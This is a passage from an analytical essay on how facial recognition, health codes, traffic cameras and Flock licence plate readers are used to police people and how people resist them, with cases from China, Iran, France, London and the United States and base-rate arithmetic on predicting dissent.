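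Beraja and colleagues needed something that sets off unrest but that the police can't influence, and they used the weather. A storm can cause hardship, and it can make it harder for people to gather or for police to respond. From 18 weather measures, a statistical procedure selected the combinations that best predicted unrest, such as thunder on a day when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They then tested whether the same weather led to less unrest where police already had more facial recognition. In simplified form, the regression is:

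unrest = *a* + *b* × weather + *c* × AI + *d* × (weather × AI)

"Weather" is the amount of unrest predicted from the weather, and "AI" is the stock of facial recognition contracts that the local police had already signed. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average. Beraja and colleagues estimate *b* at 0.918 and *d* at −0.227. Where police have an average stock of AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in "Weather" therefore raises unrest by 0.918 standard deviations. Where the stock is one standard deviation above average, the same increase raises it by 0.918 − 0.227 = 0.691, about a quarter less.

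The size of this effect is very uncertain. After adjusting for local income, population and government revenue, Beraja and colleagues estimate a reduction of about 28%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 54%.

The 25% fall is in the effect of weather on unrest, not in unrest itself. In average weather, the model predicts almost the same amount of unrest whether police have much AI or little, since *c* is only −0.008. That figure is also unreliable, because police chose where to buy the technology. MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* quotes the researchers' caveat that they "cannot directly estimate the effect" of the technology on unrest. The study is evidence that facial recognition dampens flare-ups, but it doesn't show how much calmer China became overall.

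### Ruling out other explanations

Beraja and colleagues used AI purchases by hospitals, schools and public banks as a placebo test. A well-run city might both buy a lot of new technology and have fewer angry residents. If this explained the police result, these other purchases should also appear to reduce unrest. The estimate for them was −0.044, about a fifth of the size of the police estimate, and was not statistically significant.

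They also checked whether earlier unrest or the career ambitions of local leaders could explain the result, and found no sign that either did. Adjusting for police hiring hardly changed the estimate. But police who buy facial recognition may also start tracking phones or recruit more informers. None of these checks accounts for that, so the effect could come from these measures together.

Cameras without facial recognition did not reduce unrest, but where police had bought many cameras as well as the software, the effect of risky weather fell by more than half. A more recent study, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, found a similar pattern in different data. It used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Camera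 density alone had no reliable effect on a city's total. In the most heavily watched places, cameras reduced protest within about 200 metres, though some protests may have moved a few streets away.

These are correlations, and police may buy facial recognition for reasons that also affect protest. Still, both studies suggest either that people fear being identified more than being filmed, or that police use the identifications to act before a protest grows. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* favours the second explanation for the citywide fall in protests, arguing that facial recognition lets the authorities find organisers early. If police detain an organiser the night before a march, the data will show one fewer protest but not the force police used to prevent it.

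Police departments also hired significantly fewer officers a year after buying facial recognition, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. This fits the idea that the software replaces patrols while creating work for people who check its output. The shift also leaves fewer officers on the street who could refuse an order.

### Health codes and the protests of 2022

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) take the opposing view in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. They accept that AI can identify people, filter predictable content and help rulers in the short run. But they argue that predicting who threatens a regime will always produce damaging errors, even with better AI.

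Any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which it flags them. Lowering the threshold catches more real threats but also flags more innocent people, whose anger may become a threat of its own. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "calibration dilemma". They expect governments to respond with "threshold whiplash", tightening control at sensitive moments and abruptly loosening it when people object.

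The main example is the health code, a phone-based pass that China introduced during the coronavirus pandemic. It gave each person a green, yellow or red status according to their supposed risk of infection. Depending on the colour, a person could be barred from travelling, entering public places or even leaving home. Some people received a red code by mistake and went into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal.

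In 2022, local officials in Henan Province reportedly turned bank depositors' health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest during a run on rural banks that followed a corruption scandal. Chen and Zhan describe a similar use of the codes in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance* (2025) and say they drew their examples from state media reports.

The problem in the Henan case was that officials could use a health measure against people with a legitimate complaint. They seem to have known exactly whom they were confining, so these were not false positives, and a more accurate system would have served the officials just as well or better. The case therefore does not really illustrate the calibration dilemma. It is closer to the lawless enforcement that Tilly worried about than to a badly chosen threshold.

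Open protest followed later that year. In October, banners attacking the "dictator" appeared on the Sitong Bridge in Beijing. In November, people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to express dissent without words that could be censored. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of pandemic rules since the outbreak began. The authorities also detained or pressured some protesters.

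Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that arbitrary controls had built up the anger behind these protests. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that false positives were to blame. People would probably have hated the long lockdowns even if every red code had been medically correct. The protests are also weak evidence about facial recognition. The political scientist Minxin Pei told the China Media Project that the authorities enforced lockdowns mainly through phone tracking and neighbourhood staff, and that video surveillance was of little use while people were indoors.

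The protests don't contradict *AI-tocracy* either, because its data on unrest end in 2020. Facial recognition may well reduce unrest over scattered local disputes but fail to stop protests over a grievance that most of the country shares. When protests break out in many cities at once, each participant has less reason to fear arrest, and the police can't be everywhere.

Learning about abuses like the one in Henan seems to reduce support for surveillance only slightly. Chen and Zhan surveyed 2,133 mostly young Chinese internet users in the spring of 2023. Everyone read about the benefits of surveillance, and some also read that the state had used health codes to stop people from withdrawing their money and cameras to monitor property owners defending their rights.

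This information lowered support for street cameras by 0.11 points and for phone location tracking by 0.16, on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). When Chen and Zhan added that the state also collected data on everyone, the fall for location tracking was 0.27. But average support for street cameras was about 3.35, so most respondents would still have accepted them. The study measured opinion and, despite its title, did not observe anyone resisting. People who live under surveillance may also be reluctant to criticise it, even in an anonymous survey.

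### Cameras and killings in Iran

Iran's experience with cameras involves far more violence. In September 2022, 22-year-old Mahsa Amini died in custody after the "morality police" arrested her over how she wore her hijab (Global Issues, *Iran protests*, 2025). Mass protests followed. The government responded by installing AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, many kept breaking it.

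False positives don't explain this failure very well, because the offence was common. If 300,000 of a city's million women leave their hair uncovered and the cameras are 99% accurate, the cameras correctly flag 297,000 women and wrongly flag 7,000, so about 98% of the flags are right. The state then has to punish nearly 300,000 people, many of whom broke the rule openly and have plenty of sympathisers. It needs police, courts and public consent to do that, and the cameras don't provide them.

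A much larger uprising began on 28 December 2025. According to UN News (2026), it followed the sudden collapse of Iran's currency and had spread to at least 46 cities by 10 January. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite it as evidence that cameras cannot prevent mass protest. This is true but limited, because cameras used to detect uncovered hair were never likely to prevent economic protests.

The authorities shut down internet and mobile connections on the evening of 8 January. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran was alarmed by credible reports that security forces had orders to crush the protests without restraint. The UN special rapporteur Mai Sato received many accounts of forces using military weapons and aiming at the head and chest, according to a summary of her report by HRANA, an Iranian human rights news agency. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*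 (2026) reports that in September 2026 the mission concluded that the killings "occurred on a massive scale in all provinces" and that the government had committed crimes against humanity.

The death toll remains uncertain. The Iranian government announced 3,117 deaths on 21 January. Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026) calls that figure not credible and says the organisation had documented at least 3,428 killings and believed the real number was much higher. The UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* cites a human rights news agency that had confirmed 6,221 deaths by 28 January and was investigating another 17,091, which would bring the total to 23,312 if all were confirmed. Another version of the bulletin, *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026*, gives mid-January estimates of about 12,000 to 20,000. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll may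 have exceeded 30,000.

Even the lowest figure would make this by far the deadliest use of force by enforcers covered so far. A state with advanced surveillance cameras still relied on gunfire once enough people were on the streets, and it had arrested more than 42,000 people by late January. It isn't known how many of them the cameras helped to find.

### The arithmetic of rare threats

The strongest part of Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument, which does not depend on Iran or China, is that real threats to a government are rare, so even an accurate system may flag mostly innocent people. In one of their examples, a system is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 is a threat.

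Suppose a "99% accurate" system scans a million people, 100 of whom are real threats. "99% accurate" here means that it flags 99% of real threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 of the threats and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent people, so only about one flag in 102 would be correct.

More generally, if *p* is the share of people who are threats, *s* the share of threats that the system flags, and *f* the share of innocent people it flags, then:

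share of flags that are correct = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is tiny, the result depends mostly on whether *f* is tiny too. An error rate of 1% is 100 times the proportion of threats. The table shows the same calculation with a better system, and with independent checks that must all flag a person before the police act.

| System | Real threats flagged, out of 100 | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
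|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 99% accurate | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| One check, 99.99% accurate | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Two independent checks, each 99% accurate | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| Three independent checks, each 99% accurate | 97 | 1 | 99% |

Better accuracy reduces the number of innocent people flagged, even if Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events". Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100 cuts that number by the same factor. A second check does almost as well, with only one more missed threat.

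In another of their examples, only ten people in a million are threats. A 99.99% accurate system would then flag ten real threats and 100 innocent people, so about 9% of the flags would be correct. The police could manage to investigate 110 people, but if they imprisoned everyone flagged, 100 innocent people would go to prison. Across a country of 1.4 billion people, the system would flag about 140,000 innocent people per scan.

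### Moving the threshold

The claim that better AI can only shift the trade-off needs a slightly different test, because a system's accuracy depends partly on where its operators set the threshold. Suppose that everyone receives a risk score, that the scores of innocent people form a bell curve, and that the scores of real threats form another bell curve of the same width further up the scale. If the curves are far enough apart for the system to be 99% accurate in the earlier sense, other thresholds give these results:

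| Share of innocent people flagged | Real threats flagged, out of 100 | Innocent people flagged, out of 999,900 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | almost 100 | 49,995 |
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 |
| 0.1% | 94 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 82 | 100 |

A government could flag fewer innocent people by raising the threshold, but it would then miss 18 threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe this dilemma, which exists at every threshold.

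A better system moves the two curves further apart. If they are far enough apart for 99.99% accuracy, the government can raise the threshold until the system flags only one innocent person in the million, and it will still catch more than 99 of the 100 threats. The trade-off would still exist, but it would hardly matter in practice.

The rarity of threats doesn't show that better AI must fail unless there is also some reason why prediction cannot become accurate enough.

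### Limits on prediction

One such reason is that the facts may not exist yet. Someone who will join a protest next month may not have decided to, and may have no grievance until the currency collapses. Scanning his messages today can't reveal a decision he hasn't made. A system could learn that people like him often protest when prices rise, but that gives only a probability, and many of them would stay home. For this sort of prediction, 99% accuracy is a generous assumption.

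Additional checks don't remove this limit. The table's figures are based on independent errors, but two systems trained on the same arrest records would tend to flag the same innocent people. If the second check repeated half of the first one's false positives, about 5,000 innocent people would remain flagged instead of 100. A human reviewer who defers to the machine would clear even fewer innocent people than the second check.

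Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that people adapt once they learn which words or movements attract attention. They switch to coded language, leave their phones at home or hold up blank paper, so a model trained on their earlier behaviour predicts poorly. But police can adapt too, and a system that analyses the meaning of a conversation should be harder to fool than a list of forbidden words. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that the model is "always being left behind", but they give only examples of evasion and don't measure whether people adapt faster than the police.

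Their last reason is that officials distort the data. Local governments that must meet targets for "stability" may hide incidents, while those that must show vigilance may exaggerate them. Software companies may overstate how well their products work. Better AI doesn't fix false records, but central leaders could bypass some local officials by collecting the data themselves. This would reduce one source of error and give those leaders more control.

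These are good reasons to doubt that any government will soon predict individual dissent reliably, but they do not support Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim that the perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach". How far prediction can improve is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between, say, a spontaneous protest and a plot that takes months of purchases and phone calls.

The damage from false positives also depends on how the state acts on them. A false flag that leads only to a second check the person never notices may cause no backlash. If flags lead to beatings, even a few mistakes can provoke a serious backlash, but that may not deter rulers who are prepared to kill thousands of protesters.

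### Identifying offenders after the event

Finding out who committed an offence is easier than predicting who will commit one. The police know that something happened, the question of who did it has a definite answer, and they can test that answer against other evidence. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that AI is far more reliable at confirming a suspect's identity than at picking risky people out of a whole population.

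Identification still has some of the rare-event problem if police search too widely. Suppose they have a clear picture of a man who beat a suspected thief, and compare it with the faces of a million residents. If the software wrongly matches one innocent face in 10,000, it will return about 100 false matches along with the right one. But if phone records show that only 200 people were near the scene, searching just those faces would produce a false match only about one time in 50. Police can narrow the search this way because they know when and where the attack happened, which they don't know about a crime that hasn't been committed yet.

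This makes AI more promising against vigilantes than it would seem from the argument about prediction. Police could deter mobs like those in the South African township without predicting the next attack, if they could identify the attackers in the crowd afterwards and were willing to arrest them.

But the same ability works just as well against peaceful protest. Cameras in the Moscow metro correctly identified an activist, Nikolay Glukhin, after he demonstrated alone in 2019. He took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2023 that mass facial recognition without strict legal safeguards violates the right to privacy.

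Identification can also make prediction easier, because a government that has identified the organisers of past protests no longer has to scan the whole population. Suppose it watches 1,000 of them, and one in 20 is planning another protest. A system with 99% accuracy would flag about 50 people who are planning one and ten who are not, so more than 80% of the flags would be correct. This may be how facial recognition can reduce protest in Chinese cities even if Anastasopoulos and Lian are right about the difficulty of predicting dissent among strangers. Watching past organisers would not help against people who had never protested before, and many of them join in when there is a sudden national grievance.

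### Hidden discontent

A government that deters protest may learn less about what its citizens want. The economist Timur Kuran calls it "preference falsification" when people conceal their real views under social or political pressure. Anastasopoulos and Lian use the idea to argue that surveillance can produce a fragile calm, because citizens feign loyalty and rulers believe them.

Such a calm can be fragile. Suppose 100 people all want the same change and differ only in how many others must be protesting before they will join. One person will protest alone, another needs one companion, another needs two, and so on up to a person who needs 99. The first goes out, the second joins him, and eventually all 100 are on the street.

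Now suppose a new camera frightens only the first person, so that he too won't protest alone. Then nobody protests, and a count of unrest would fall from 100 people to none, although nobody has changed their mind about the government and 99 people are no more afraid than before. If he later loses his fear of the camera, perhaps because he sees it make an obvious mistake, all 100 could protest again the next day.

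The fall in unrest that Beraja and colleagues found could be partly of this kind, since their data don't measure what people privately think. It could also last longer than the example implies, because people can hide their discontent for decades, and their fear of being identified may not fade if the cameras really do identify them.

Surveillance might also reveal some of the discontent it drives out of public view. Xu (2020) starts from the problem that dictators don't know how much each citizen opposes them, so they can't tell whom to repress and whom to win over with benefits. Digital surveillance could supply some of that information, since people may write to a friend what they would never say at a demonstration. But once they know the police read their messages, they may misrepresent their views there too.

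When discontent surfaces, the amount of violence depends heavily on how rulers respond. China's government relaxed its pandemic rules within weeks of the November 2022 protests but punished some of the protesters. Iran's government responded to the January 2026 protests with mass killing.

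## France and London: the destruction of traffic cameras

Drivers in France and London attacked traffic cameras, whereas protesters in China and Iran mostly confronted the state that owned the cameras. The drivers were resisting enforcement, but they directed nearly all of their force at equipment. Both governments are elected, so the drivers also had legal ways to oppose the fines and charges.

### What speed cameras did for French roads

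French drivers once ran little risk of punishment for speeding. A driver could exceed the limit by 10 km/h for more than 2,000 hours before police caught him, according to a survey cited in *Improving the safety effect of speed camera programs through innovations* (Blais and Carnis, 2015). Officers tolerated most speeding, and many fines went unpaid. President Jacques Chirac declared road safety a priority in July 2002, and the first automatic cameras came into service in November 2003. Speeding tickets rose from 110,000 a month to 502,000. The average speed of cars fell from 89.5 km/h in 2002 to 79.3 km/h in 2012.

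Blais and Carnis applied an interrupted time series, which tests whether a trend shifts when a policy begins, to monthly data from 2000 to 2011. In the abstract, they link the cameras to a fall of 19.7% in "traffic fatalities and crashes with injuries", but in the detailed results this figure applies only to crashes with injuries. In their model, that fall is associated with Chirac's announcement, with no significant further drop when the cameras arrived. Deaths fell by about 27%, from which they estimate that 20,040 lives were saved by the end of 2011.

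The 27% also combines the effects of the announcement and the cameras. The estimated change in monthly deaths per 100,000 people is −0.17 for the announcement and −0.13 for the cameras, compared with an average of 1.04 before the cameras arrived. The cameras' estimated effect is therefore about an eighth of the earlier death rate, or roughly 80 lives a month. That probably includes some of the effect of heavier drink-driving penalties, which began only four months before the cameras. Blais and Carnis add that safer vehicles and demographic and economic changes could have contributed to the long decline in casualties.

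The early decline fits the idea that deterrence depends on the risk people perceive, since there were no automatic cameras in July 2002.

### The yellow vests

In July 2018, the French government cut the speed limit on many secondary roads from 90 to 80 km/h. Ministers called it a safety measure. According to The Local's *Dozens of France's new 'invincible' speed cameras have already been vandalised*, many rural protesters were convinced that it was an extra tax, collected through fines. By October, the press had reported a sharp rise in damage to cameras since the change, and the MP Gouttefarde (2018) cited these reports in *Dégradations des radars automatiques* when he asked the interior ministry how many had been damaged. The yellow vest movement began the following month over fuel taxes, and the attacks on cameras spread with it.

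In January 2019, the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, said that protesters had vandalised almost 60% of France's speed cameras. Mediapart's *Yellow vests knock out 60% of all speed cameras in France* gives the total as 3,200, which makes his figure about 1,900 cameras. Later estimates reached 75% and then 80%.

These percentages overstate the destruction. Castaner was counting cameras that protesters had "neutralized, attacked, or destroyed", in the words quoted by MercoPress' *Protesting “yellow vests” have vandalized 60% of France's speed camera network* (2019), and many of those were only covered with paint or tape. When the ministry answered Gouttefarde in 2021, it counted 24,160 cases of light damage since January 2017, 1,948 heavily vandalised cameras and 1,663 destroyed ones. About 87% of the damage was light, and the average camera must have been lightly damaged seven or eight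 times. But protesters destroyed nearly a quarter of all fixed cameras between November 2018 and March 2019.

The Local reports that France's national road safety agency put the cost of the destruction at €60 million for repairs and €300 million in lost fines. Adding the two overstates what the country lost, because drivers kept the €300 million. A protester who saw the cameras as a tax might have counted the lost fines as a success.

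The state rebuilt the network with turrets, which are harder to reach because their cameras sit on tall posts. The 2020 budget provided for 1,200 of them by the end of that year at a cost of €190 million, according to the MP Naegelen, in *Sécurité routière*. Attackers soon damaged turrets too, including eight of the 14 in the Aude département. The interior ministry told another MP, Cazenove, that police had begun using surveillance cameras to watch the most frequently attacked speed cameras. Courts gave some attackers suspended sentences and imprisoned some repeat offenders. By 2022, damage had fallen back to near its 2016 level, according to the government's reply to Lelouis (2023), in *Sur l'ampleur de dégradation des radars*.

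### Did the sabotage cost lives?

In February 2019, 253 people died on the roads of mainland France, 37 more than in February 2018. Mediapart reports that the road safety department blamed the increase on the destruction of traffic cameras. The columnist Lichfield (2019) argued in *Why the yellow vests are accountable for over 100 deaths in France* that the movement was accountable for more than 100 extra deaths by early April.

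Castaner had some evidence for the connection. Many of the covered cameras could no longer take photographs but still measured speed, and he said they recorded four times as many violations as usual in December 2018 (Highways Magazine, *Rise in French road deaths blamed on speed camera vandalism*, 2019). Drivers apparently sped up when they could see that a camera was covered. But the cameras only measured speeds nearby, and most fatal crashes happen elsewhere.

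The destruction of cameras may have increased road deaths, but probably by less than officials implied. If cameras prevent about an eighth of road deaths, they would prevent about 27 in a month like February 2018, when 216 people died. Losing three-quarters of the cameras might then add about 20 deaths, even if drivers adjusted immediately, but the actual rise was almost twice that.

Some of the rise in deaths could be chance. If the underlying risk had stayed the same and deaths were independent events, deaths would rise by at least 37 between two such months about 4% of the time. Crashes with several victims and changes in the weather make large swings more common than that. Cyclist deaths were the highest for any February in ten years, which may partly reflect how many people were out cycling. Blais and Carnis caution that other factors may have contributed to the earlier fall, and the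 same applies to this rise.

Opponents of the lower speed limit argued from the same figures that the 80 km/h limit itself had increased deaths in January and February. The junior interior minister, Laurent Nunez, rejected that claim in April 2019, in an exchange on a question from the MP Cinieri (2019). Two months of data were too little to prove either side right. Over the whole of 2019, deaths in mainland France were almost unchanged from 2018. The lower limit was in force for all of 2019 but only half of 2018, so it may have offset some of the harm from the sabotage. The sabotage may well have caused deaths, but nobody has established how many.

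### London's emission zone

London's ultra-low emission zone (ULEZ) charges drivers £12.50 a day if their vehicles don't meet its emissions standards, and cameras identify those vehicles by their number plates. On 29 August 2023, Mayor Sadiq Khan extended the zone to every London borough, and Transport for London (TfL) planned 2,750 cameras for the new area, according to City AM's *ULEZ camera vandalism ‘will not stop’ London expansion*.

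Guernsey Press (2023) reports that 95% of vehicles met the standard by the end of October, so most drivers owed nothing, although fees still came to about £730,000 a day. A Facebook group with more than 40,000 members urged people not to pay and celebrated the vandalism.

The attacks began well before the new charge. Inside Croydon's *Police investigating 300+ cases of ULEZ camera vandalism* (2023) cites a BBC finding that people had vandalised or stolen more than 10% of the cameras between April and mid-August. By the end of August, police had logged 510 reports, about 159 of theft and 351 of damage, according to City AM's *ULEZ*. A member of the public who later asked the Metropolitan Police for its list of offences said it had more than 1,700 entries by March 2024.

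A crowd-sourced map run by activists gives a much higher figure, 4,536 attacks since March 2023. The map may include attacks that nobody reported to the police, and a single police report can cover several cameras. South West Londoner reports that only half of the cameras in the borough of Bexley were working. TfL says only that the full cost is "significantly lower" than £45 million. The Barking and Dagenham Post reports that the information regulator let TfL withhold borough repair bills because publishing them might encourage "competition" among the vandals.

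Police caught very few of the attackers at first. They had made two arrests by the end of August 2023, one of which led to a charge, according to BBC News' *Ulez*. In 2024, the Metropolitan Police disclosed that it had arrested and proceeded against six people for damaging the cameras since 2019. That is about one person for every 280 entries in the police list, although one person may have committed many of the offences. In Becker's terms, the chance of capture was tiny. The camera network could identify a vehicle and bill its keeper, but it did little to help identify a person on foot.

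The authorities then made the cameras harder to damage, which RAC's *Vandalism of ULEZ camera leads to ‘armoured’ response to vigilantes* calls an "armoured" response. Police also made more ambitious arrests. In July 2025, they detained eight people on suspicion of conspiring to destroy cameras, White (2025) reports in *Eight arrested over conspiracy to destroy London’s Ulez cameras*. They also suspected one of the men of threatening and harassing a team that had come to repair a camera.

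The longest sentence came in October 2026, when a judge jailed a 63-year-old man for 15 years for blowing up a camera in 2023. The jury had convicted him of causing an explosion likely to endanger life. The Metropolitan Police's *Man jailed for 15 years over ULEZ camera explosion* (2026) reports that he acted because he opposed ULEZ and that the judge found a "terrorism connection". Although cameras had taken over the job of stopping drivers, attacks on them still put repair crews and passers-by at risk.

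Vandals also made the system charge drivers who had never entered the zone, by turning two cameras in Chingford, on London's north-eastern edge, towards roads outside it. TfL promised to cancel the penalties, according to BBC News' *TfL to refund charges from vandalised Ulez cameras*. The cameras had read the number plates correctly, so a more accurate plate reader would not have prevented these false positives.

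### What the protesters won

French protesters won a partial easing of the 80 km/h limit, with some départements allowed to return to 90. But the government also installed radar turrets that can track more than 100 vehicles across both sides of a four-lane motorway, according to The Connexion's *Tough new radars brought in as 80kph limit is eased*. Sabotage may have had little to do with the concession, because the yellow vests were also blocking roads and motorway toll booths across the country.

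In London, the scheme survived. Voters re-elected Khan by 11 points in May 2024, although his main rivals had promised to scrap the expansion. Within hours, vandals were cutting down cameras again. Khan came closest to a concession in 2023, when he shelved a possible charge on all cars with combustion engines in central London, according to a report relayed by City AM, but nothing in the report connects that decision to the vandalism.

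The number of people affected may explain much of the difference. France's lower speed limit slowed almost everyone who drove on rural roads, whereas the London charge applied to about one vehicle in 20. A government can more easily ignore sabotage when most voters don't have to pay.

### The machine, the rule or the charge

French drivers had lived with speed cameras for 15 years when attacks on the cameras surged in 2018. The cameras were much the same, but the speed limit had changed, so most of the new anger was probably about the limit or the fines that came with it. Those two are harder to separate, because a driver may resent having to slow down or only having to pay. Some yellow vests objected to the fines, complaining that the cameras took money from the poor.

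Timing is less useful in London for telling whether people objected to the cameras or the charge, because the outer boroughs received both together. The five worst-hit boroughs on the activists' map are Bexley, Bromley, Havering, Hillingdon and Croydon, all on the outskirts, where the charge was new. This might mean that people objected to the charge, but most of the new cameras were there too, and residents of the outskirts depend more on their cars.

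The best evidence of hostility to machines comes from attacks on equipment that issues no fines. In the spring of 2026, vandals damaged about 200 traffic-light sensors in Cambridgeshire and ten more in Sleaford, Lincolnshire. According to Lincolnshire County Council's *LCC condemns action after traffic light damage in Sleaford*, a group calling itself "Blade Runners", the nickname of London's camera vandals, said it was fighting "intrusive technology". One man claimed that the devices were weapons. Similar attacks followed in Warwickshire. Warwickshire County Council's *Traffic camera vandalism* attributes them to false rumours that the sensors emit harmful radiation, and notes that the devices record no personal information.

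These vandals had no rule or charge to object to. But their number is unknown, and a handful of people could have damaged 200 sensors. The shared nickname doesn't show that any of them had attacked cameras in London. They also seem to have feared what they imagined the sensors did, so their motive may differ from that of a driver who dislikes speed cameras and knows exactly what they do.

A better test would change one thing at a time. France came close to running one when some départements restored the 90 km/h limit and others kept 80. If drivers mainly objected to the rule, attacks should have fallen further where the old limit returned, even with the cameras still in place. A researcher could calculate:

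effect of the rule = (change in attacks where the limit rose) − (change in attacks where it stayed at 80)

The comparison would be imperfect because the angriest départements may have been the quickest to restore the old limit. An authority could isolate the effect of fines by keeping its cameras and speed limit but sending warnings instead of fines on some randomly chosen roads. It could isolate the effect of automation by having officers impose the same fines at the same rate as the cameras. Surveys show only modest differences in how fair drivers expect cameras and officers to be, which suggests that automation by itself adds little to the grievance.

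But automation can lead people to resist a law even if they don't object to automation itself. France had speed limits before 2003, and drivers had little reason to fight a rule they could break for 2,000 hours without being caught. Once cameras were installed, drivers were regularly fined for breaking the same rule. If a legislature sets a strict limit on the assumption that police will overlook most violations, people may tolerate the limit only as long as police do so.

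## United States: attacks on Flock licence plate cameras

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, makes automated licence plate readers, which photograph passing cars so that police can look up where a car has been. Its cameras in the United States don't issue the kind of fines or charges that angered many of the drivers who attacked cameras in France and London. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) reports that people had vandalised the company's cameras in at least 36 states by August 2026, a figure that NPR compiled from local news.

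### How local cameras form a national network

A Flock camera sits on a roadside pole, usually with a solar panel, and photographs each passing car. Software reads the licence plate and records the car's make, model and colour, and details such as dents and bumper stickers. Police can therefore search for a car without knowing its plate. SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* gives the example of a search for a "red pickup truck with a dog in the bed". Flock says the cameras do not identify the people in the cars.

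Officers can search old pictures or get an alert when a camera detects a plate on a "hotlist" of stolen or wanted vehicles. In Hartzog's terms, Flock automates surveillance and much of the analysis but leaves enforcement to people.

According to Flock, each customer owns its data and decides who else can search it. More than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use the system, and many share their data, so an officer in one town can search cameras in thousands of other places at once. A lawsuit in Virginia revealed that cameras had recorded one resident 526 times in four months, or about four times a day, and another 849 times, or about seven times a day.

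A town that buys a few cameras may not know who is using them. In Pflugerville, Texas, more than 400 agencies had accessed the city's system although only 83 had authorisation, according to *Fight Creepy ALPR Cameras*, a campaign page by the American Civil Liberties Union. Flock has usually deleted pictures after 30 days, but that doesn't remove copies other agencies have already made. The contract may also allow much longer storage. *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the Los Angeles Police Department's inspector general found an agreement that let Flock keep data for five years.

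Americans in the sheriff and FBI experiment trusted the local agency more, but federal agencies can also benefit from a camera that a sheriff buys. Thousands of agencies run their own searches, but they all depend on one company's software. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) warned that the California city's plans would put its plate readers, fixed cameras, community video feeds and drones on a single Flock platform.

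Estimates of the network's size conflict because some count every company's plate readers. Whittaker (2026) reports in *Vigilantism comes for Flock* that Flock has at least 135,000 cameras, and links to DeFlock, a campaign group that maps plate readers using information from the public. But DeFlock's total, 133,607 in August, covers all makers. SlashGear puts Flock's share at 82%, or around 110,000. Flock's own figure is more than 120,000, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). DeFlock's map is probably incomplete, and Flock's figure may include the ordinary video cameras it also sells. A reasonable estimate for Flock alone is therefore 110,000 to 120,000.

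### The attacks of 2026

Washington Examiner's *Leftist vandals bent on destroying Flock cameras that pose ‘danger for radicals’* (2026) reports that anonymous activists had been claiming attacks online since 2025, and describes a broader aim of sabotaging law enforcement. The attacks drew more attention in February 2026. Tech Newsday's *Flock surveillance cameras are being destroyed across the U.S* (2026) attributed the attacks that month to anger that immigration authorities could use the cameras' data in raids. Around the same time, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, Ring, dropped a partnership with Flock after a Super Bowl advert provoked a boycott, according to BGR's *People Across The US Are Tearing Down Flock's Traffic Cameras*.

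*Citizens Destroy Flock Cameras in Bold Strike*, an early report by Landes, counted attacks in five states. In August, NPR counted 36 states. The number of attacks may have risen less steeply than these counts suggest, because a single damaged camera puts a state on the list, and local reporters are more likely to cover a broken camera once the subject is national news.

Whittaker writes that by early September people were destroying cameras almost every day, but calls the attacks a "drop in the ocean" of Flock's network. Destroying three cameras a day for a year would remove only about 1% of it. By comparison, French protesters destroyed nearly a quarter of the country's fixed speed cameras in five months.

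Other opponents have stayed within the law. In Crystal, Minnesota, a man regularly stood beside a camera and blocked its view with a sign on a long pole. More than 25,000 people registered for a week of protests and education sessions in August, according to the organisers.

Police have had limited success against the vandals. Whittaker reports that an Ohio grand jury declined to charge a man accused of destroying a camera. The jurors may have sympathised with him, or they may have found too little evidence for a trial. Grand juries deliberate in secret, so their reason is unknown. If other grand juries refused to charge vandals out of sympathy, better detection would do little to deter vandalism, because those caught would still go unpunished.

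### Police misuse

Some police officers have used the cameras to track people they know. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), compiled by the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, lists 197 incidents of misuse or error. In Lufkin, Texas, an officer faces 100 felony counts for allegedly searching more than 10,000 times for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew. A search can help an officer confront someone, though it is not itself violence. A Florida deputy allegedly tracked a woman he had met while guarding the set of a television show, and then pulled her over.

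Many of the cases date from July and August 2026, and audits uncovered several of them. Police departments had probably started checking their search records after the bad publicity, so the cluster may not mean that misuse rose. Audits will still miss some misuse because officers can enter vague or meaningless reasons for a search. Officers in Norfolk, Virginia, made 230,000 searches in two years. For nearly a third of these, they gave only "cj", "stolen" or "inv" as the reason, and one officer repeatedly typed "la la la la".

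The ACLU reports that Denver's records show more than 1,400 searches of the city's Flock data for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) since June 2024. Flock says that it does not share data with ICE by default but that its customers may. Some officers have used Flock data for immigration enforcement without the consent of the local government that supplied it.

In May 2025, a sheriff's deputy in Texas searched 83,000 Flock cameras across the country for a woman suspected of having had an abortion. The Institute for Justice says her abusive partner requested the search. Audits can catch an officer who breaks his own department's rules by stalking his ex-wife, but they can't resolve a disagreement between a town that bought cameras to find stolen cars and a distant police force that uses them to enforce laws the town's residents reject.

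### Why most of Roseville's alerts were wrong

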